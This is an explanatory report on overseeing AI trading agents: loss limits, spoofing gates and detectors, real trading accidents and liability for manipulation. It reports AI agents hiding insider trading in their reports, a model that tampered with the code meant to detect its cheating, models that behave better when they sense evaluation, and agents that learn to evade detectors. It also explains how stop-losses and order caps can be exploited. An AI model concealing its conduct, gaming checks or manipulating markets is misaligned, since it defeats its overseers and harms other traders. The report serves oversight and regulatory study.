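Forced sales at prices well below normal are often called fire sales. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, predatory traders sell alongside a forced seller and buy back later. This makes the fire sale worse, so the forced seller gets less than it would have from a quiet sale.

Suppose the forced seller has 10,000 shares, the price is $10, and each share sold lowers the price by $0.0001. Another trader, the predator, could sell 5,000 shares at the same pace as the forced seller, wait for the forced seller to finish, and buy them back. Alternatively, if the owner of the 10,000 shares has a stop-loss at $9.60, the predator could trigger the sale by selling 4,000 shares short. The table leaves out trading costs.

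| | Owner's 10,000 shares | Predator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the market price | $100,000 | None |
| Quiet sale in small orders | $95,000 | None |
| Predator sells 5,000 shares alongside | $91,250 | $3,750 |
| Predator triggers the stop-loss with 4,000 shares | $91,000 | $4,000 |

The owner loses $9,000, although the stop-loss was supposed to limit the loss to about $4,000. The predator's account shows a profit as soon as its own sales push the price down, so a loss limit on that account never triggers. Halting the owner's agent instead would have left the predator with nothing to exploit, provided the owner had not borrowed to buy the shares.

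The predator also needs enough capital and must know about the stop-loss. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that this kind of trading is profitable when the market is illiquid and the forced seller's position is large compared with what other traders can buy. It is most intense when there are few predators. The fall in price can then force other traders to sell. Their best-known example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 while its trading partners allegedly sold the same assets.

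Most individual agents on retail accounts are too small to attract such attention, but their stop-losses could together be a worthwhile target if many of them run the same software with the same default settings. Wang and Saxena also warn that an agent with fixed rules may be the only visible trader in a thinly traded option, so its waiting orders could reveal those rules to someone who then trades against it.

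### The JELLY attack on Hyperliquid

On 26 March 2025, an attacker on Hyperliquid, the cryptocurrency exchange that hosted Alpha Arena, used the forced liquidation of one account to push that account's losses onto others. The attack involved perpetual futures on a small token called JELLY.

Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025) describes three accounts behind the attack. One took a $4.1 million short position, and the other two took long positions of $2.15 million and $1.9 million. The positions almost cancelled out, like those in the Mango Markets scheme, but each account could lose only its own deposit.

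Hyperliquid liquidates accounts whose deposits become too small for their positions. According to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, a position passes to a shared vault once the account has less than two-thirds of the required minimum. If the vault isn't enough, the exchange closes the position against traders on the other side, even if they want to keep their contracts.

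FXStreet (2025) reports that the attacker withdrew the deposit behind the short position, which forced the vault to take over the position. According to CoinDesk (2025), the attacker also bought JELLY tokens outside Hyperliquid, which raised the price. The price rose fast, and the vault lost money on the short. CoinDesk puts the paper loss at $13.5 million and FXStreet at $12 million. Reports also disagree about the size of the short position, but Arkham's figure of $4.1 million is plausible, since a short of that size loses $12.3 million if the price quadruples.

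The liquidation limited the short account's loss but moved the rest to the vault, whose depositors hadn't chosen the position. The attacker's long accounts gained from the same rise in price.

Hyperliquid's validators, the people who run the computers behind the exchange, eventually stopped the losses by voting to remove the JELLY contracts, according to a statement from the exchange that ForkLog reproduced. Hyperliquid closed the positions at a price that gave the vault a profit of about $700,000, by FXStreet's count. This imposed losses on traders who had bet on a rise, including some who had nothing to do with the attack. The Defiant reports that Hyperliquid's foundation then promised to refund traders with long positions as if their contracts had settled at $0.037555 a token, and that the exchange announced changes to its risk controls. The exchange's statement excluded flagged accounts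 from compensation.

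## Do losses lead a person to review the agent?

A loss limit leads to a useful review only if six steps all work. The system has to measure the loss and send an alert, and a person has to read it. That person must then be able to stop the agent, find out what it did and decide whether it may trade again. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would work only 53% of the time.

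### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Regulators have documented two trading accidents in enough detail to check these steps. The first happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new order-routing code to one of eight servers. That server still contained code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

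In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion, and lost over $460 million. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell European shares worth $58 million. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, and an algorithm began to sell the other $189 billion in small pieces. It had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes later. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of continental European shares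 was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

| Step | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the problem | The monitoring screen ran late and showed inaccurate figures | The risk system showed the unwanted position |
| Send an alert | 97 error emails, but no alert about the position | 711 warnings in one window, then hundreds of alerts to other teams |
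| Read it | Staff generally didn't read the emails | The trader overrode the warnings, and a monitoring desk didn't pass on the alerts |
| Stop the trading | After about 45 minutes | After about 14 minutes |
| Find the cause | Staff misjudged it and made the problem worse | The trader found the mistake |
| Decide what must change | Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant | The bank changed its limits within 11 days |

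Neither accident involved an AI agent or market manipulation by the firm. The accidents are an easier test of human review because nobody was hiding anything and both firms wanted to stop the trading as soon as they noticed it.

### Losses show up late

No loss limit stopped the accidents at Knight and Citigroup. In both firms, people reacted to the size of a position. At Knight, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. The Citigroup trader checked the risk system at 09:07, expecting a long position of $1.075 billion from a client's trade, and saw a short position of $800 million that was growing fast.

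A loss can reveal a problem later than a position does, because a firm's own trades can hide the loss. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Valuing the positions at those prices would have made them look better than they were.

An earlier accident at Citigroup shows the delay more clearly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes it in its *Final Notice* (2024). In May 2018 the bank bought 2 million shares of one company in a closing auction but failed to send the matching sale. The purchase equalled about 85% of a normal day's trading and raised the closing price. The bank lost $2.7 million the next morning, when the price fell back.

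Knight had loss limits that shut down trading automatically, but only for certain strategies of one trading group. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a position limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, so a connected limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

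Knight relied on staff to watch a screen. The screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

Knight's best warning came before it had lost any money. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order router and an error in the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the accident.

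Citigroup's trading system showed its trader 711 warnings in a single window that displayed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click, without scrolling down. One of those should have shown the total value of the order, but it showed only that the system couldn't calculate the value because market data was missing. A final window did show a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK".

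Two teams could still have caught the mistake. The desk that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds but didn't pass them on. As the market fell, the covering desk's staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, received no answer and followed up four hours later.

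People may stop reading alerts that come too often, which is known as alert fatigue, and the Citigroup cases contain some evidence of it. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a window that contained a relevant warning, and the bank traded with the wrong price limits until the trader noticed how slowly the orders were filling. The trader said these windows appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. This is one person's explanation of their own mistake, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The bank's auditors reported that year that nobody checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate, so the bank was also poorly placed to find out.

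Alert fatigue is a plausible problem for the owners of trading agents too. Robinhood, for example, alerts customers to every trade. An agent that trades ten times a day produces over 200 alerts a month, and its owner could easily miss a message about a large loss among them.

### How long it takes to stop a system

The regulators' notices give times for three accidents.

| Accident | Who noticed | Time until someone stopped it |
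|---|---|---|
| Knight, August 2012 | Senior staff, at the market's opening | About 45 minutes after the opening |
| Citigroup, May 2021 | The exchange | 18 minutes after the exchange noticed |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | The trader, 10 minutes after the first orders | Over 3 minutes after the trader noticed |

In the 2021 accident, Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. It had sent 1,066,493 by the time staff cancelled them. At a constant rate that takes about half an hour, so the software had probably been running for 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. A lack of alerts can mean that the monitoring is broken. Citigroup's own monitoring produced no alert because a software bug had switched off the control that should have detected duplicate orders. Four months earlier, staff had asked for a redundant check to be turned off, and the bug disabled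 this control as well.

Even the fastest of these responses would be too slow to prevent some of the harm agents could cause. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents that believed a fake headline sold their shares within about four minutes. A person who needed 14 minutes to detect and stop them would intervene only after the crash.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technical staff looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too, so more orders went wrong. If Knight had halted the system first, the wrong guess would have lost the firm little money.

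Citigroup's trader knew the cause but still needed several attempts to cancel the order. Automatic controls did more to limit the damage, having blocked or suspended $418 billion of the $444 billion (94%).

There is little direct evidence on whether firms can stop AI systems. The best available is the survey of US banks cited by Wang and Saxena, but it doesn't show how quickly a bank could use its kill switch. In 2018 Citigroup's auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave it unable to monitor properly when someone used a kill switch and when trading resumed. The AFM adds that firms may find it harder to detect and halt bad behaviour in complex models, because it is hard to explain why a model placed a given order.

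### When a loss leads to the wrong repair

An earlier loss did lead Knight to conduct a review. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices in the live market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding an item to a checklist. It didn't check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes that would stop the exact same problem from recurring.

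Such a narrow review could make a manipulative agent worse. Suppose an agent loses $1,250 because somebody trades with its fake bid. A reviewer who asks only how to avoid that loss might make the agent cancel its bids faster or place them further from the market price. The agent would then lose less often and spoof more profitably. To correct the agent, the reviewer has to ask why it placed a bid that wasn't meant to be filled.

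Asking the agent about a loss may not help, because in experiments by Onyame and colleagues, language-model agents that traded on inside information usually concealed its role in their reports. AFM advises against treating text from a language model as evidence unless a person has checked it against the original data. It also wants firms to record each model version, any retraining or change to the model's objective, and each human intervention. These records would help a reviewer tell whether an agent's behaviour changed before the loss or had been the same for months.

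A review can also produce good limits that later weaken. After the 2022 accident, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion cap on the total value of a basket of orders and lowered the cap on each order in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. Its New York desk had had a hard limit on total basket value since 2013.

Another control suspended orders in a share once its price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since, so the bank now restored it to 5%. In a different system, traders changed a cap on order size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes were increases, but the traders didn't know they needed approval.

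### Losses that a trader hides

Citigroup's trader wanted to find the mistake, but a trader who fears dismissal may prefer to hide it. Nick Leeson, who traded futures for Barings Bank in Singapore, put losing trades into an error account numbered 88888 and kept the account's losses out of his reports to London. He could do this because he ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades. The official inquiry found hidden losses of £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million a year later. They reached £827 million by the time the bank collapsed in February 1995.

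Barings thought that Leeson was making large profits, so a loss limit based on his reports would never have triggered. The bank did have warning signs. It kept sending money to Singapore to cover deposits on his positions, and in 1994 its auditors recommended separating his two jobs, but the bank didn't do so in time.

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, hid gains as well as losses. At the end of 2007 he concealed a profit of about €1.4 billion, because reporting it would have revealed how much he was betting. The bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed his positions in January 2008. Its investigators later counted more than 70 alerts that staff had failed to follow up properly.

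A trading agent would find it harder to hide losses as Leeson did if the broker measured its profit and loss, since the agent couldn't change the broker's records. The risk is greater when an agent writes its own reports or can edit the code that monitors it. AFM describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then also concealed what it was doing and tried to modify the code meant to detect such behaviour. The experiment didn't involve trading, but it is a good reason to measure losses outside the model.

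### What does a loss tell a reviewer?

Even if every step of the chain works, the reviewer still has to decide whether the agent was manipulating the market or losing money on legitimate trades. How much a loss helps with that decision depends on whether manipulative agents lose money more or less often than legitimate ones.

Take 10,000 imaginary agents, of which 100, or 1%, manipulate the market. In any month, 2% of the honest agents breach their loss limit, which makes 198 breaches. If b is the share of manipulators that breach theirs, the chance that an agent with a breach is a manipulator is

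(0.01 × b) / (0.01 × b + 0.99 × 0.02).

The table shows the results for three values of b.

| Manipulators that breach in a month | 1% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches by manipulators | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Breaches by honest agents | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| Chance that an agent with a breach is a manipulator | 0.5% | 1% | 9% |
| Reviews needed to find one manipulator | 199 | 100 | 11 |

If manipulators breach the loss limit in 20% of months, a breach is useful evidence because it raises the chance of manipulation from 1% to about 9%. A second breach in another month would raise it to about 50% if the months were independent, but they probably aren't, because an honest agent with a poor strategy tends to keep losing.

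If manipulators breach their loss limits in only 1% of months, a breach makes it less likely that an agent is a manipulator. Reviewers would find an average of one manipulator in every 100 reviews if they chose agents at random, but only one in every 199 if they chose agents with breaches. This case matters most to the argument for financial limits, because agents will keep using manipulation that is profitable.

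These percentages are invented, and the losses in Prediction Arena suggest that real honest agents may breach their limits much more often. If honest agents breached in 20% of months, manipulators that breached at the same rate would not stand out.

Profitable manipulators sometimes lose at least as often as honest traders. If the manipulators' results vary as much as those in the simulation by Tsaknaki and colleagues, a breach of the loss limit gives the reviewer almost no evidence of whether the agent is manipulating the market.

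The reviewer must also be able to recognise manipulation, which requires seeing the agent's orders and cancellations as well as its profits. Large firms don't always have this ability. In another case, the FCA fined the same Citigroup company £12.6 million for failures in detecting market abuse.

### Spoofing that lasted for years

Profitable manipulation can continue for years, as spoofing did at JPMorgan before the bank's $920 million settlement in 2020. The CFTC found that between 2008 and 2016, traders in precious metals and US Treasury futures, including the heads of both desks, placed hundreds of thousands of orders they meant to cancel. The settlement included $172 million in gains that the bank had to give up and $312 million in compensation for people who had lost money.

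JPMorgan did receive warnings, including alerts from its own surveillance, questions from the exchange and a complaint by one of its traders. The CFTC found that the bank failed to investigate them adequately. Alarms that are better than a loss limit can therefore fail at the same later steps of the chain as the emails at Knight. These warnings were better because they concerned the manipulation itself, so someone who followed them up would have known what to look for.

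### How much can people oversee?

According to Computer Weekly, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that relying on a person in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated systems of governance and accountability may be needed. AFM, by contrast, calls ongoing human oversight essential.

The two regulators disagree less than this suggests. Breeden is talking about approving every action, while AFM wants people to keep checking that models are ethical and serve their intended purpose. AFM also notes that fully autonomous agent trading was not yet widespread in April 2026 and that firms' AI systems typically still operated under approvals designed by people. The harder disagreement will come if firms want to remove those approvals. AFM suggests making a named person or company responsible for every agent that can place, change or cancel orders,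 which would at least settle who must answer an alert.

The Citigroup accident partly supports each side. The trader knew what the position was supposed to be and so noticed the mistake before either monitoring team did. But the same trader had already overridden hundreds of warnings and confirmed a sale of $196 billion. People seem better at noticing that a result makes no sense than at checking a long series of routine approvals, which is a reason to let automatic controls stop an agent and have a person investigate before it restarts.

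Reviewing agents only after they breach a loss limit also takes much less work than approving every trade. Suppose a broker has 150,000 agent accounts, about as many as Robinhood had in September 2026, and each agent makes ten trades a day. Approving every trade at ten seconds each would take about 87,500 hours a month, or about 550 full-time staff. If 2% of the accounts breached a loss limit each month and each review took an hour, the broker would need about 19.

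Staff can feasibly review accounts after a loss, but they would be looking at the wrong accounts if manipulators breached their limits less often than honest agents.

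## What can stop manipulation that makes a profit?

A loss limit never stops an agent whose manipulation keeps earning money. Brokers and exchanges can instead block suspicious orders or check past orders for manipulation, and legal penalties larger than the gain can deter it.

### Blocking suspicious orders

Fake orders mislead people more easily when they are large compared with the rest of the book, so a pre-trade control can target their size. Suppose 10 lots (standard batches of shares) normally wait at the best bid and another 10 at the best ask. A control that rejects any order above 20 lots stops a fake bid for 60 lots but allows six bids for 10 lots each. A cap of 20 lots on an account's total waiting bids would allow only two of the six. Unlike a capital limit, this cap depends on how much other people are bidding rather than how much money the agent has.

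Nandi and colleagues tested such controls, which they call gates, in their simulated market, TradeGauntlet. The full set of gates rejects an order if

- the order alone is larger than twice the normal quantity at the best price,
- it would spread the account's waiting bids, or its waiting asks, over a third price,
- it would trade with one of the account's own orders, which is a self-match, or
- it would take the account's waiting orders on one side above a total cap, usually also twice the normal quantity.

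Separate rules check the order record afterwards and raise alerts. One flags self-matches, and the others flag waiting orders that an account cancels soon after trading on the other side of the book, as a spoofer does.

### Two language models behind the gates

Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session, the model traded for 12 simulated minutes and made one decision a minute. It always had an honest task, either to buy 40 lots as cheaply as possible or to act as a market maker, posting both bids and asks. The sessions differed in the gates, in how prices responded to waiting orders, and in whether the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

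Only 15 sessions raised an alert, all of them market-making sessions without gates. Every alert was for a self-match. In the table, fills are the average number of lots that the model both bought and sold.

| Market maker | Self-matches, no gates | Self-matches, all gates | Fills, no gates | Fills, all gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 10 of 30 sessions | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
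| Haiku | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Across both prompts, the gates reduced Sonnet's legitimate trading by 3.2 lots a session, or about 15%. Most of that reduction probably had nothing to do with self-matches. Of the 89 orders that the gates rejected, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, 16 would have been self-matches and 9 exceeded the total cap. A broker that kept only the self-match check would have removed the same alerts, probably while blocking less legitimate trading, though Nandi and colleagues didn't test this. In the buying task, where neither model raised an alert, the total cap lowered the share of the order that Haiku completed by 5 percentage points, from about 60%.

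The absence of alerts behind the gates is weak evidence of how the agent behaves. Sonnet still tried to trade with itself 16 times. The total cap can hide spoofing attempts in the same way. In the example above, the cap allows 20 waiting lots, but the rule for several orders that are large together needs at least 30 to raise an alert, so it can never act on an account behind the cap. A broker that wants to know how an agent behaves therefore has to record rejected orders as well as alerts.

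Neither model spoofed while doing an honest task, which is mildly reassuring. But unlike Byrd's spoofing trader, the models didn't learn from rewards, and 12 minutes gave them little time to discover a strategy. Sonnet refused all 240 requests to design a spoofing strategy that would avoid the rules. Ordinary search programs, however, found strategies that set off none of the fixed rules in the simulated market.

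### How much does a cap on waiting orders remove?

Nandi and colleagues measured how much a strategy gains from moving prices by running it in two versions of the same market. Waiting orders affected prices in only one version, and the gain is the difference in the agent's final wealth between the two.

Nobody knows exactly how strongly fake orders move prices, so the analysis used several assumptions about the price response. One was a deliberately strong response, and others came from a day of Nasdaq data on individual stocks. The table shows how much of the gain disappeared when the cap was twice the normal quantity at the best price.

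| Price response | All waiting orders affect prices | Only orders near the best price do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 37% | 16% |
| Fitted to Intel | 39% | 24% |
| Fitted to Microsoft | 44% | None |

Halving the cap removed about 59–67% of the gain if all orders affected prices, and roughly half if only nearby orders did. The percentages in the middle column are rough because they compare the best results of several searches, some of which were scored on different simulated days. If prices instead jumped once bids outnumbered asks by a certain margin, the looser cap removed none of the gain and the tighter one removed all of it.

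Even these reductions may be overestimates. In ABIDES, a more detailed simulator in which over a thousand artificial traders react to one another, waiting orders of six times the normal quantity moved the price no further than orders of the normal quantity. If real markets are similar, a cap that shrinks fake orders would leave much of their effect.

A strategy can gain from the price response and still lose money overall. All the strategies did lose money, except possibly some under the tightest cap, because they paid the gap between bid and ask on every trade, so a loss limit might have stopped them. The gain would matter more to somebody who had to make those trades anyway and could use fake orders to get a better price. A gain also doesn't prove manipulation, because with the Microsoft response, an honest market maker that rarely changed its orders gained more from the price response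 than any of the searched strategies.

A cap also restricts honest traders. The looser cap had almost no effect on programs that split up a large purchase, but it reduced that patient market maker's volume by 31%, with no detectable change in its profit. The tighter cap removed more of the manipulator's gain but kept the two larger market makers almost entirely out of the market.

Limiting cancellations can harm honest traders just as much. One gate blocked new orders once an account had cancelled over 90% of its orders in the past half hour. In one-hour sessions with this limit and the other gates, a large honest market maker traded 75% less, mostly because it kept hitting the cancellation limit. Market makers cancel orders constantly because they have to update their prices.

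### Finding manipulation afterwards

Because surveillance happens after the trade, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't block a customer's order. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector on seven measurements of an account's orders, such as the share it cancelled. The detector flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the searched strategies, 15 of 100 sessions of an honest large market maker, and none of 400 sessions of four other honest programs.

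The perfect detection rate is less impressive because the detector had trained on strategies of the same type. Even with that advantage, its false alarms are a problem. A US trading day contains about 32 stretches of 12 minutes, so a market maker like this one would trigger about five a day. The fixed rules can be worse. In 34 of 40 sessions in another test, they flagged an honest market maker that replaced its orders every three minutes.

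Even so, a flag from such a detector can be a better reason to review an agent than a loss. Of the 10,000 imaginary agents in the previous section, 100 manipulate the market. If the detector checks one session of each agent, catches every manipulator and flags 3% of the honest agents, the rate across all five honest programs, then 25% of the flagged agents are manipulators. If it flags 15% of the honest agents, only 6% are. Among agents that breached the loss limit, at most 9% were manipulators, and the detector can also catch manipulators that don't lose money.

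All of these controls check orders, so they are unlikely to catch a false press release. AFM wants surveillance to cover the data that trading models read. The EU's ban on manipulation includes "any other behaviour" that sends false signals, but AFM suggests the ban may need a new interpretation to cover poisoned data.

### Who has to look?

EU law divides surveillance among several parties. Exchanges, and firms that arrange or carry out trades professionally, must look for suspicious orders and report them to the regulator. Firms that trade by algorithm must also test and monitor their systems and, as the AFM explains, keep records that let them reconstruct a trading decision.

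In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, the legal scholars Azzutti and Ringe and the computer scientist Stiehl doubt that this is enough. They write that firms largely assess their own systems, so regulators don't know how a firm's algorithms work together. Exchanges also have a conflict of interest, because they compete for trading volume and strict surveillance can drive customers to a rival.

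The most serious gap is that each exchange monitors only its own market. If the shares and the contract in the earlier settlement example trade on different exchanges, neither exchange sees the whole scheme. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) proposes a central EU data platform that would let supervisors follow trading across markets. The platform would help here only if its data also showed that both accounts had the same owner.

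### Making the expected gain a loss

A penalty can work even if most manipulation goes undetected. A manipulator who cares only about money gives up when

chance of punishment × penalty > gain,

where the penalty includes paying back the gain. Suppose an agent makes $5,000 a year by spoofing, and its owner has a 5% chance of being caught and punished. The penalty must then exceed $100,000. If better surveillance raises the chance to 20%, a penalty above $25,000 is enough.

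By this formula, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the penalty. Azzutti argues that in practice the chance matters more, partly because people give little weight to a punishment that is severe but unlikely or far off. JPMorgan's spoofing case fits that view. The settlement was about 5.3 times the gains the bank gave up, so the prospect of it should have deterred a bank that saw more than a 19% chance of punishment. But the settlement did not come until four years after the spoofing ended.

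### When the agent can't pay

The formula also assumes that the manipulator can pay. If a court can take only what is in the agent's account, the largest possible penalty is the starting capital plus the gain. The table shows how likely punishment has to be to deter a $5,000 gain.

| Starting capital | Largest possible penalty | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,700 | $6,700 | Over 75% |
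| $10,000 | $15,000 | Over 33% |
| $45,000 | $50,000 | Over 10% |
| $95,000 | $100,000 | Over 5% |

A capital limit can therefore weaken deterrence, since an agent with less money has less to lose. The table uses a gain of $5,000 for every account, which is roughly right for false news and some spoofing. If the gain shrinks in proportion to capital, as in plain buying and selling, the required chance stays the same.

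The penalty has to reach beyond the account, to the owner or the firm. Azzutti notes that software can't own assets or be sued. He also doubts that ordering a firm to switch off an agent would work as a punishment, because the firm could change a few components and start it again. A fine on the owner or the firm gives them a reason to install gates, pay for surveillance and choose a different training objective.

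Many owners of small accounts couldn't pay $100,000 either, and few could recognise spoofing in a list of orders. Brokers and developers are better placed to prevent it. A broker sees all its customers' orders and can reject them, while a developer decides what the agent learns. But a broker that had to pay for every customer's manipulation might ban agents or reject many honest orders. Azzutti counts such over-deterrence among the costs of enforcement, and favours liability rules that also reward firms for monitoring their trading and reporting suspicious cases. Some EU countries, such as Germany, can't prosecute a company for a crime.

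Azzutti also considers writing the expected penalty into the agent's objective. The law would have to be precise enough to turn into numbers, and he thinks the current definitions of manipulation are too vague. Byrd's detector, which reduced the reward for trades that looked like spoofing, is a working example for one narrow kind of manipulation. This approach is also risky because a learning algorithm can raise its reward by becoming harder to detect instead of manipulating less. A firm that trains an agent against one detector should use a different one to monitor it.

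### When nobody chose the manipulation

A regulator or court has to find someone liable before anyone pays a penalty. Azzutti examines four legal concepts that are difficult to apply when a firm sets a learning algorithm to maximise profit and the algorithm learns to spoof without anyone at the firm knowing.

| Concept | What the regulator would have to show | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody meant to mislead the market | The firm asked only for profit, and software has no intent in the legal sense |
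| Foreseeability | A reasonable person would have expected this behaviour | Even experts may be unable to predict what the algorithm learns |
| Negligence | The firm took less care than it should have | No settled standard says how much care is enough |
| Causation | The firm's conduct led to the harm | Many algorithms and people influenced the price |

US authorities can punish manipulation only if they prove intent. Criminal cases in the EU also require intent, but regulators there can impose administrative penalties without it. Azzutti says that even then they usually need evidence of something like negligence, because honest market makers also cancel many orders. Azzutti and colleagues argue that if nobody can explain an algorithm's decisions, holding anyone responsible can become impossible in practice. The firm then keeps the profit at other people's expense.

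Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than it was. In several experiments, learning algorithms whose only goal was profit have now discovered manipulation. A firm that trains an algorithm this way without checking for spoofing can hardly claim that it could not have imagined the result. This argument is weaker against a customer who connects a finished agent to a brokerage account and has never heard of spoofing.

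One proposed solution is to define manipulation by its harm instead of its purpose. Under one version, which Azzutti discusses, trading is manipulative if it pushes a price without any information to justify the change. Regulators could measure this without asking what the trader intended. But somebody who sells a large holding to buy a house also pushes the price down without any information about the company. A harm-based rule would need an exception for such trades, and applying it might require regulators to consider purpose again.

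AFM holds firms accountable whatever their models do. It also proposes that any agent created by another agent should have the same regulatory status as its parent. A firm then couldn't escape its duties by letting its software create new traders.

### Do the safeguards survive retraining?

A firm might train an agent not to manipulate, test it, and then retrain it a month later on new market data. AFM warns that the later training can weaken the earlier safeguard. This risk applies to language models as well as to trading algorithms that learn from rewards. Training a language model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in other areas, and AFM reports that the effect appears stronger in more capable models. AFM therefore wants firms to be able to show that their safeguards still work after deployment and after every retraining.

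AFM doesn't say what evidence would be enough. One possibility is to run the old and new versions through the same simulated markets and compare every order they try to place. If an agent completes 30 sessions without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean sessions. This needn't be expensive, since TradeGauntlet's 1,680 sessions cost $18.60 in model fees, or about one cent each.

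Firms that rent a language model may not control when it changes. The AFM wants their contracts with model providers to preserve records and traceability, because a firm can't retest an agent after an update it doesn't know about.

Passing such a test is limited evidence, because some models behave well when they detect that they are being evaluated. AFM therefore tells regulators not to rely on built-in safeguards alone and to monitor what models do in live trading.
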